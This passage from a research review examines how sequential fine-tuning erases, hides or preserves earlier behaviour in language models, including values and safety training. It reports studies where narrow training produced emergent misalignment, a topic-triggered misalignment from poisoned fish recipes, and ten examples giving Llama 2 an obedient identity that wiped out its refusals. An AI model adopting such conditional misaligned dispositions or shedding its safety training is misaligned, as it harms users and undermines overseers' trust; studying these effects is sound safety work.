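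This is interference, but its cause is uncertain. Ramezani and Xu do not compare the result with a copy of GPT-2 trained on the same amount of neutral text, so general drift could explain some of the fall. GPT-2 had also received no training as an assistant.

### One shared direction or several?

The best evidence for a broad shared direction comes from emergent misalignment. According to Rao and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a "toxic persona" feature inside the model whose activity strongly predicts emergent misalignment. A single feature would explain why training on bad code affects answers about other subjects, and why training on correct answers in one subject can repair damage from another.

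But one direction does not describe everything that changes. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each of their eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also gave all 104 resulting models the usual test for emergent misalignment, which produces one overall rate. This rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the average size of the changes, but it left about 40% of the variation in the eight behaviours unexplained. Pairs of models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Retesting the same model on different questions produced a gap of only 0.07.

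Hunter and colleagues also found more than one dimension. A statistical analysis of 19 of their traits produced three groups of traits that recurred in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation. The first combined narcissism, power-seeking and appetite for risk, the second contrasted agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness, and the third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Good traits did not always rise together. For example, SFT on cooperation made the models less agreeable, more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests.

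An earlier experiment compared the directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations of 24 models. Every pair of directions had a positive cosine similarity, largely because of a component that all the models shared. After that component was removed, the directions for traits that ought to be opposites pointed in opposite directions no more often than random pairs did. Much of what the models had in common was therefore the effect of fine-tuning itself, not a scale from good to bad.

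These results are evidence against a single direction for all values, but the universalism–relativism experiment requires only a narrower one, for one stance across four subjects. Agarwal and Choudhury's successful reversals make such a direction plausible, since a preference that can be isolated and reversed must be fairly self-contained. Their failure to chain rankings suggests that the direction would not extend to other value conflicts.

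Even if subjects share a direction, a model can learn to treat them differently. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some to questions that mentioned fish or the sea, even when they were not about recipes. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

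## How much do language models forget, and does size help?

Measured losses range from almost none to nearly all of a model's above-chance score on a test, and training settings explain much of the variation. Larger models often lose a smaller share of their initial above-chance score, but they can lose more points because they start higher. Most of the experiments here used tasks that differ without contradicting each other, so their losses come from interference rather than deliberate overwriting.

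### Five tasks in a row

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in succession: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. They tested the models before and after on areas including general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension.

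The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on both tests, so the last column divides the drop in the reading score by how far the original score was above 25%.

| Model | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Reading before | Reading after | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 28.7 | 24.5 | 42.7 | 30.1 | 71% |
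| BLOOMZ 3B | 30.0 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 73% |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |
| LLaMA 7B | 37.3 | 24.1 | 41.4 | 27.6 | 84% |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.3 | 29.9 | 44.5 | 37.6 | 35% |

Luo and colleagues concluded that larger models forgot more. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the starting score, averaged over the five stages of fine-tuning. On knowledge, forgetting rose from 9.5% in the smallest BLOOMZ model to 18.4% in the largest.

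But the smallest model had little accuracy to lose. Harmon and colleagues give a formula for the most a model can forget on a multiple-choice test, (ka − 1)/(k − 1), where a is its starting accuracy and k is the number of options. By this formula, BLOOMZ 1.1B could forget at most 2.9% of the questions and BLOOMZ 7.1B at most 10.8%, and both forgot nearly that much. Luo and colleagues themselves point out that models of every size ended close to random guessing. On reading, where scores stayed above 25%, the largest BLOOMZ model lost the smallest share.

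Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, forgot far less than LLaMA did. Earlier training on varied instructions may therefore protect a model from forgetting. However, BLOOMZ 7.1B, which also had such training, forgot more than BLOOM, its untuned counterpart.

### The case that size helps

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion, that larger pretrained networks forget less, mainly from experiments on image classifiers. They pretrained networks on about 14 million images, then fine-tuned them on five classes of small photographs and then on five others. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five classes, while one of the same type with 86.7 million parameters lost less than half a percent.

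Their main measure is the forgetting frontier, the best second-task accuracy reached at each level of first-task accuracy. To find it, they trained on the second task at several learning rates (step sizes) and recorded both accuracies during training. The frontier therefore describes what a model can keep with well-chosen settings, whereas Luo and colleagues measured what it kept with one fixed set of settings.

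Larger networks forgot less if they had been pretrained, but size made little difference in networks that started from random weights. In the pretrained networks, the features for different classes overlapped less as size increased, which should reduce interference.

The evidence from language models was preliminary. Ramasesh and colleagues trained models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters first on film reviews and then, for longer, on Wikipedia. Larger models achieved a higher best combined accuracy on the two. But larger models predict both kinds of text better anyway, so this result doesn't show whether they forget less.

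The same paper contains results that resemble Luo's. The researchers fine-tuned networks on photographs of house numbers, then retested them on the pretraining task, which had about 26,000 categories.

| Network | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0 million | 37.9% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 0.3% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 0.9% |
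| Largest vision transformer | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 30.2% |

Both ResNets lost almost all their accuracy, so the larger one lost more points because it had started higher. The larger vision transformer kept nearly two-thirds of its accuracy. The two papers' results therefore conflict less than they appear to. When training removes nearly all of an ability, the points lost depend on the starting score, and a benefit from size can appear only when some of the ability survives.

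### Newer models

More recent studies do not show a single trend. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after a stage of further training, usually one that developers had carried out for release. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, much less than earlier experiments had suggested, and larger models usually forgot a little less. Models lost the most on questions about culture and factual knowledge, but often improved at mathematics. These results may understate forgetting, since developers tend to release the versions that turned out well.

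Narrow training data caused more forgetting. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on programming problems, showed consistently high forgetting. Part of this was due to answer format, as some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs or ignored the instruction to answer with a letter.

Two controlled comparisons found no benefit from size. *RL's Razor* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three lost about the same amount of old performance for a given gain on the new task. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that larger models consistently forgot more across a wide range of sizes. It suggests that size helps mainly when the new dataset is very large, as in continued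 pretraining.

The learning rate may matter more than size. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that catastrophic losses begin above a critical learning rate, and that suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. The main findings were the same in Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the damage appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem. The learning rate threshold could explain some of the conflicting results on size, because the same rate might be safe for one model and too high for another.

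Forgetting also varies between tasks in the same sequence. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Adding simple replay raised the final average score by only 0.5 to 0.7 points, so there was probably little forgetting to prevent. In a sequence of 11 tasks, one model scored 52% on school mathematics without replay and 64% with it, but it did slightly better without replay on two other early tasks.

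*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports large losses in ten leading closed models of 2026 after sequential fine-tuning. These figures are unsafe to use because the paper describes the models' weights as inaccessible and does not explain how anyone trained them.

### Questions that flip

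Because gains can offset losses in a total score, *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also measures the share of a model's earlier correct answers that it lost.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, then loses 90 of them and gains 70 others. Its score falls by only 2 percentage points, but it now misses 13% of the questions it used to get right.

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning changed many more of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers than its drop in accuracy would suggest. After 200 training steps on instructions and answers, the model's accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it chose a different answer to 32.8% of the questions. Some of those changes may have been from one wrong answer to another. If none were, the two accuracies imply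 that about 17% of the questions went from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right.

A model can also switch between right and wrong answers to the same question several times during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports this for many questions, based on tests of models at successive points during SFT and reinforcement learning. On average, up to 25% of the questions in a test were ones the model answered correctly at some point in training but got wrong at the end.

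Some flips come from chance rather than lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues drew answers partly at random, so some questions would flip if they tested the same model twice. Their correction for guessing covers a model that picks evenly among the options, but not one whose reasoning reaches the right answer only some of the time. Testing the model twice before further training would give a baseline for those flips.

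### Longer pretraining

More pretraining improves a model but can also make it easier to damage through fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens was better than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse than the other at following instructions and about 2% worse on a reasoning test. It performed at the level of a version with half as much pretraining.

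To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining had made the models more sensitive to changes in their weights. The gains from extra pretraining outweigh this sensitivity at first, but beyond some point the sensitivity outweighs the gains.

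Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had far fewer tokens per parameter, so it may not have reached the point where the decline starts. Ramasesh and colleagues did not see it in image classifiers either, where longer pretraining always improved the forgetting frontier.

### Formulas for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a formula to the results of 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, and measured how well they still predicted pretraining text:

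L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

- L₀ and L are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning.
- D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning data.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- p is the fraction of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data.
- A, B, E, α and β are positive constants, fitted separately for each kind of text.

For computer code, A is 85, B is 1,512, E is 0.05, α is 0.61 and β is 0.33. With 30 million tokens of code and no pretraining text mixed in, the formula gives a loss that rises by 0.62 for the smallest model and 0.12 for the largest, which means the probability of the correct next token typically falls by 46% and 11%, respectively. If pretraining text makes up 1% of the mixture, the loss rises by 0.15 and 0.06 instead.

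The constant E does not strictly measure forgetting, since training further on pretraining text alone would also raise the loss a little. This happens because developers end pretraining with a very low learning rate, and fine-tuning starts again at a higher one.

The formula predicts the final loss to within about 0.5% of its total value on average, but the error is larger relative to the rise in loss. Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so their larger models were also trained on more tokens. The formula may underestimate forgetting in a small model like OLMo-1B, which was pretrained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter.

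Kalajdzievski studied a single model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and varied the number of parameters trained by changing the size of the LoRA additions. Forgetting here means how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the tokens that the original model would have chosen on Wikipedia text. It rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

forgetting = s − c × (fine-tuning loss)

The slope c was 1.73 for instruction data and 1.06 for news articles, so lowering the fine-tuning loss by 0.1 added about 0.17 or 0.11 to forgetting. A second formula predicts forgetting from the amount of training:

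forgetting = S − K[(a/P)^α + (b/T)^β]^ρ

P is the number of parameters trained and T is the number of training steps. The other letters are fitted constants, with α and β having their own values. As P or T grows, the bracketed term shrinks and forgetting rises towards S. Because P counts only the trained weights, this is consistent with the finding that larger models forget less.

Kalajdzievski concluded that stopping early or training fewer parameters does not avoid forgetting, because both also reduce learning. But neither formula includes the learning rate, which *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found to be decisive.

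### Applying these figures to opposed objectives

When two objectives require different answers to the same prompt, successful training on the second replaces the old answer by design, whatever the model's size. A formula could at most predict the damage to other abilities, and none of these formulas has a term for whether the new data contradicts what the model learned before. Bethune and colleagues' formula predicts less forgetting with less new data, but when Clemente and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on contradictory facts, ten facts destroyed more unrelated knowledge than a thousand did.

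For cross-domain conflicts, the figures are more useful as a baseline, because training can weaken a value even when the new data do not oppose it. Kalajdzievski gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused 32. After training on news articles it refused 24, and after training on instructions and answers, 16. The sample is small, but the drop is another reason to include neutral training in experiments on opposed values, as Hunter and colleagues did.

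Like the bounds on spillover, a rise in average loss doesn't show whether a model will become more universalist or more relativist. Average loss may also be too coarse to register the change. In Tamuly's experiment, training on Rights moved the Family margin by 1.58. If that shift came entirely from one 50-token answer, it would be about 0.03 per token, less than the constant E in Bethune and colleagues' formula.

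Size could still matter for cross-domain conflicts if larger models represent the two subjects more separately. Tamuly tested only one size, but repeating the experiment on larger models from the same family would test this. The comparison would need to use the share of the first phase's shift that the second phase undid, because a model that moves further in the first phase has a larger shift that can be undone.

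## Is the earlier behaviour erased or only hidden?

Much of the earlier behaviour often survives in the weights, at least when it consists of facts or skills. A low score shows only that the model no longer gives its old answers. To check whether anything remains, researchers retrain the model and see whether it relearns the old behaviour faster than it first learned it. They also change the prompt and see whether the behaviour returns without retraining.

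### Savings in relearning

*Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory* (Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham, 1993) applied the relearning test to an expanded version of Ratcliff's recognition experiment. Direct tests had shown catastrophic loss in standard backpropagation networks, but when measured by relearning time, these networks kept at least 80% of what they had learned. Networks that add hidden units as needed kept as much as 90% in one version and over 95% in another.

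The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus devised this measure, called savings, for human memory in 1885. It is usually the share of the original learning time that a learner saves when relearning. If a network needs 100 rounds of training to learn a list and 20 to relearn it, the savings are 80%.

An earlier experiment suggests that savings can overstate memory. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment. After training on the twos, their network got 12.5% of the ones right. Three rounds of retraining raised this to 86.3%, and five rounds to 97.5%. They also retrained the network on the ones mixed with threes, which were new to it. It did about equally well on both for the first five rounds, and the ones came out ahead only over the first 25 rounds. The two sets were equally hard for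 a new network to learn, so this advantage showed that some trace of the ones remained. But much of the early improvement probably came from a general readiness to learn addition, which would be counted as memory if relearning time were simply compared with the original learning time.

Retraining on only part of the old material gives clearer evidence that the rest survives. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a network 100 random pairs of patterns, disturbed it by training it on five new pairs, and then retrained it on some of the original 100. At first, the pairs they left out improved almost as much as the ones they retrained, even when they retrained only ten. Because the pairs were random, those ten contained no information about the other 90, so that information must still have been in the weights. Learning the new pairs had moved many shared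 weights away from their old values, and retraining on a few old pairs moved them back toward those values, which improved the other old pairs too.

### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a language model. The test used 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer. Starting from random weights, the model first trained on statements about 100,000 of these people. It then trained on questions and answers about the same people (Task 0), and finally on questions and answers about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

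Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each on half of the Task 0 data for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of Task 1 scored 96%. A model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, so nearly all the facts had survived.

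Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a loss of task alignment, which here means the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task, not alignment with human values. The model already knew the facts when Task 0 began, so Task 0 only taught it to give them as answers to questions. Task 1 had to teach both new facts and how to answer with them. Its first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as Task 0 had, which suggests they were undoing what Task 0 had taught.

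The later steps of Task 1 moved the weights in new directions, especially in the bottom layers, which are nearest the input, so Zheng and colleagues tried freezing those layers. Ordinary sequential fine-tuning left the model with 11% accuracy on Task 0. Freezing the bottom seven layers, and stopping once accuracy on Task 1 passed 99%, raised this to 44%. They also tried four other techniques that store no old data. Among runs that kept Task 1 accuracy above 99%, the best of these reached 22.6% on Task 0. One of the four reached 31%, but its Task 1 accuracy was only 96%.

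Freezing was far from a complete remedy. The recovery test shows that the model still held about 96% of the answers, but with freezing it gave fewer than half of them. Another remedy, mixing in a fifth of the old data, brought Task 0 accuracy to 77%.

### A shared shift and a slow erosion

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism by which so much knowledge can seem to disappear in 150 steps and still be in the model. They also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two sets. People in group A had answers from the first set, and people in group B from the second. After training a model on both groups, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second set.

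Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about group A, so the recovery had to come from information still in the weights.

Questions about a person's home town all have similar wording, so the model represents them partly in the same way. Early in fine-tuning, the updates push all these representations towards the new answers. Suppose that for one person in group A, the model gives Boston, the correct city, a score of 5, another city from the first set a 3, and the highest-scoring city from the second set a 1. If fine-tuning adds 6 to every city in the second set, that last city now scores 7 and the model answers wrongly, but Boston still scores higher than the other city from the first set. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's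 scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline, which came from separate changes to each fact.

The shared shift shrinks again once the model has learned the individual new facts, because by then it interferes with them. Palit and colleagues saw the old facts recover in the same way in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly assigned cities. The old facts did not recover when the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products, because the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer and the shift stayed useful. Even then, removing a single direction from each weight update brought most of the old facts back. A model that never recovers by itself may therefore still hold the old information.

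Hidden knowledge does not last indefinitely, though. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped writing with the missing rules but could still interpret them in text for orders of magnitude longer, until random drift in the weights destroyed that ability too. The time until the models stopped using the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until they could no longer interpret them was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the first time and quadruple the second, which lengthens the period when the knowledge is hidden but intact.

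### Which task does the model infer?

In 2023, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan argued that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt more than it damages the model's ability to do each task. The model's answer then depends on two things:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

A model's score depends on which tasks it might infer from the prompt, how likely it is to infer each one, and how often each leads to a correct answer. Suppose a model infers the right task 90% of the time, answers correctly in 80% of those cases, and is always wrong when it infers another task. Its score is 72%. If fine-tuning cuts its chance of inferring the right task to 10%, the score falls to 8%, although the model is as good at the task as before. A prompt that makes the task clearer could restore the score.

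Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this idea by changing activations. They gave a model worked examples of a task and recorded the average outputs of the ten attention heads that contributed most to correct answers. The sum of these outputs, called a function vector, acts as a signal for that task. After fine-tuning on other tasks, adding the old task's vector raised scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, by an average of 7.3 points in one set of runs. In another case, subtracting the new task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Neither method changed the weights, so the model must have kept some unused ability. The gains from adding a vector are probably a little overstated, because Jiang and colleagues tried five layers and reported the best result.

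Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, recovered forgotten answers by changing the prompt. They collected questions that models had answered correctly before later training and incorrectly after it. In one case, a model had to judge how two sentences were related and replied "Health and Wellness", a category from a different task. For each question, they used a computer search to find a meaningless string of text to add to the end. With these strings, the models answered more than 90% of the forgotten questions correctly.

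This result is weaker than it looks. The search ran separately for each question and targeted either the right answer or the beginning of a correct explanation. Some of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the search might also succeed on a model that had never learned the task. Sun and colleagues also gave the models the first part of a correct explanation. Llama 2 13B needed the first 40% of the explanation to regain its old score on one task, but they found that giving more than 20% could reveal information about the answer.

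### Recovery before the document returns

Forgotten material can also return while a model trains on something else. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles, taking ten steps on each in turn. They went through the list five times in the same order. During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, this fall had reversed more than half of the rise.

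They call this anticipatory recovery. It was stronger in larger models, and it disappeared when they shuffled the articles on each pass. With a fixed order, the model seems to represent neighbouring articles more and more alike, so training on one also lowers the loss on those next to it. The effect is almost as strong backwards, which suggests that the model is not predicting what comes next.

The other articles did not contain the first one's text, so this too is evidence that forgotten information survives. But the recovery depends on repeating the same sequence. Tamuly's model trained on each value objective only once, so it had no repeated sequence to learn.

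### Facts and preferences

If a model recovers someone's birthday, it must have stored the date, but it may recover a preference by learning it again. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat began with a perfect score on a test of refusing harmful requests. Training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut the score to 0%, and training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, but ten refusals might also be enough to teach a model to refuse. Training a model that has had no safety training on the same ten refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

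Preferences also resemble task alignment more than they resemble knowledge. Pretraining probably exposed a language model to both universalist and relativist arguments, and value training changes which ones it favours. Later fine-tuning could undo that preference without removing the model's knowledge of the arguments. Evidence that models retain facts is therefore weak evidence that they retain values.

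There is some direct evidence of hidden dispositions, such as the misaligned answers that Dubiński and colleagues brought back by asking for a code-like format. The evidence on political opinions is less clear. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used SFT to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of typical Democratic and Republican survey answers. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed the resulting preference, however strong it had been. (DPO left more of it in place.)

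Liu and colleagues also tried to change models' answers without retraining them. Among models that leaned Republican after two stages of training, one intervention changed 10% of the answers if the model had been neutral after the first stage, but only 2% if it had already leaned Republican. This difference could be a hidden effect of the earlier training. But the comparison included every model below a certain level of agreement with Democrats, so the more resistant models may have leaned further Republican.

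### A relearning test for a value stance

A relearning test could show whether any trace of a trained stance remains after later training. It could follow *Lost but not erased* (2026), which took speech models that had switched from one language to another, retrained them on the first language, measured their accuracy every 100 steps, and estimated how many steps they needed to reach a fixed threshold. The paper repeated the test with different random seeds to estimate the uncertainty.

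For Tamuly's model, a similar test could go as follows:

1. Train one copy towards relativism in Family, and a second copy for the same number of steps on neutral pairs.
2. Train both copies towards universalism on the same Family questions until their margins match and the first copy's relativist shift has disappeared.
3. Train both towards relativism again, and count the steps until the margin on new Family questions has risen by a fixed amount, such as 0.8.

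If the first copy needs 60 steps and the second needs 100, the earlier training has saved 40% of the steps. The test uses relativism because the original model favoured universalism, so a return to universalism could just be a return to its pretrained behaviour. Step 2 uses a same-prompt conflict because Tamuly's cross-domain training undid only 7% of the shift in Family, so with that kind of training there would be almost nothing to relearn.

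The margins should match on each question, not just on average. If the neural tangent kernel were fixed, two copies with identical margins would relearn at the same speed under plain gradient descent. So any savings would mean that the first round of training had changed the kernel, making the model easier to move towards relativism. At the start of step 3, each copy should also serve as its own DPO reference model, so that every pair gives an equally strong training signal.

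Step 3 should use newly worded answers of equal length, or the first copy might relearn faster only because it has retained certain phrases. Before that step, it would also help to measure both copies' margins under a range of prompts, including some that resemble the first round of training. If the first copy is more relativist than the second under some of them, part of the stance has survived, and a user could bring it back without retraining.

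## Does the order of training decide what the model keeps?

Order often matters a great deal because the most recent training usually has the strongest effect. In several experiments, safety behaviour suffered more than other skills when it was trained first. But a model also tends to return towards its earlier behaviour when later training stops reinforcing what it has just learned.

### Why the latest training tends to win

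Overlap between two subjects alone does not make the order of training matter. In the three-weight example, training moved Rights by −3 and then Family by +2, and the margins ended at −2.28 and +0.92. Training Family first gives the same result, because the two changes to the weights add together. Order matters when each stage continues until it reaches a target, such as −3 for Rights and +2 for Family.

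| Training | Final Rights margin | Final Family margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shifts, in either order | −2.28 | +0.92 |
| To a target, Rights first | −1.89 | +2.00 |
| To a target, Family first | −3.00 | +0.66 |

The last stage makes up for earlier interference, but the interference it causes remains because no stage follows it. SFT is more like training to a target, since its loss stays high until the model gives the desired answers. DPO can be more like a series of fixed shifts if each stage uses the current model as its reference, because the training signal then resets at the start of each stage. Order may therefore have mattered less in the universalism–relativism experiment than it would under SFT. Tamuly never trained the same two domains in both orders, so the results can't show whether it did.

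With SFT, a task's place in the training order can greatly affect how well the model retains it. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in turn, starting with identifying a customer's intent and ending with chatbot replies. A model trained on intent alone got 99.5% right, but after the other three tasks the score was 25.9%. The model had scored 89.7% before any fine-tuning, so the later stages lowered the score far more than the first had raised it. When Laskar and colleagues reversed the order, the model scored 98.9% on intent, which now came last. On chatbot replies, which now came first, it scored 27.4 for word overlap with a reference reply, compared with 42.3 for a model trained on that task alone.

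### Safety before or after other skills

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training order affects safety training and capability training equally. The researchers paired three capability tasks with three safety tasks and fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on each pair in both orders, using three random seeds.

The capability tasks were ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning with five options) and CommonsenseQA 2 (yes-or-no questions). The safety tasks were ToxiGenQA (judging whether a statement about a social group is toxic), BBQ (questions that invite stereotyped answers) and SaFeRDialogues (responding gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark). The table shows how many percentage points each task lost when the model was trained on it first and on the other task in the pair second.

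| Capability task | Safety task | Capability lost when trained first | Safety lost when trained first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGenQA | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
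| CommonsenseQA 2 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

Safety scores fell more than capability scores in all nine pairs, by an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8. Ung and colleagues saw the same pattern at other learning rates.

Part of the gap reflects how far above chance the model scored on each task. CommonsenseQA 2 and ToxiGenQA both have two options, so guessing gives 50%, but the model scored only 61% on CommonsenseQA 2 and 91% on ToxiGenQA. The above-chance score on CommonsenseQA 2 fell by 84% when ToxiGenQA followed it, almost as much as the ToxiGenQA score fell in the opposite order (92%). It fell by 67% when BBQ followed, while the above-chance score on BBQ fell by only 21% when CommonsenseQA 2 came second. In the pairs that combine ARC or CommonsenseQA with ToxiGenQA or BBQ, safety scores still lost at least twice the share that capability scores did.

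The two largest losses may have more to do with the answer options than with safety. Half of the BBQ training questions give too little information, so the right choice is "can't answer". ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer, and training on them may teach the model to stop choosing "can't answer". If half of the test questions also lack enough information, a model that never chose that option could get at most half of BBQ right. The model scored 55% on BBQ after training on ARC and 51% after CommonsenseQA.

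When Ung and colleagues added a third training stage with 5% of the original safety data, safety scores recovered almost completely, while performance on the capability task fell slightly.

Developers often start from a model that already has safety training, so they can choose only the order of what comes afterwards. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on computer code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Both models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning than before, whatever the order, and the size of the increase depended largely on which task came last.

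### Biased forgetting

Ung and colleagues also found that safety losses were uneven across social groups. They call this biased forgetting and measure it as one group's drop in accuracy minus the overall drop. The largest value was 10.09 points, in a model trained on ToxiGenQA and then CommonsenseQA 2. That model's overall accuracy on ToxiGenQA fell by 38 points, so its accuracy for the worst-affected group fell by about 48.

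Some group will almost always lose more than average, so a more informative test is whether the same groups lose most after each task. ToxiGenQA covers 13 groups, and statements about Muslims had the largest drop after every capability task. Jewish and Native American people were also among the five worst-affected groups after various tasks. The rankings after ARC and CommonsenseQA put about 85% of pairs of groups in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.69).

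The pattern was different in BBQ, where age and disability were always among the four worst-affected of nine categories, and religion was always among the four least affected. How badly a group is affected therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the group. The ToxiGenQA results measure how well the model recognises toxic statements, not how often it would write them.

### Sharp minima and bent paths

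Ung and colleagues attribute the greater decline in safety to the curvature of the loss, which is the main cause of early damage to a task that a model has just learned. The loss rises by at most about ½ρd², where d is the distance the weights move and ρ is the maximum curvature. If ρ is 2 for one task and 20 for another, moving the weights by 0.1 can raise the first task's loss by up to 0.01 and the second's by up to 0.1.

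Curvature was much higher after training on BBQ and ToxiGenQA than after the capability tasks. It was lower after SaFeRDialogues, which the model forgot least of the three safety tasks. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting between tasks. But with only six tasks, some other difference between them could explain both the curvature and the forgetting.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* how later training could do harm even when the new task's gradient starts out with almost no component in the few directions where curvature is sharp. The gradient changes as the weights move, and it can turn towards those directions. If later training moves the weights only in other directions, the sharp curvature should do little harm.

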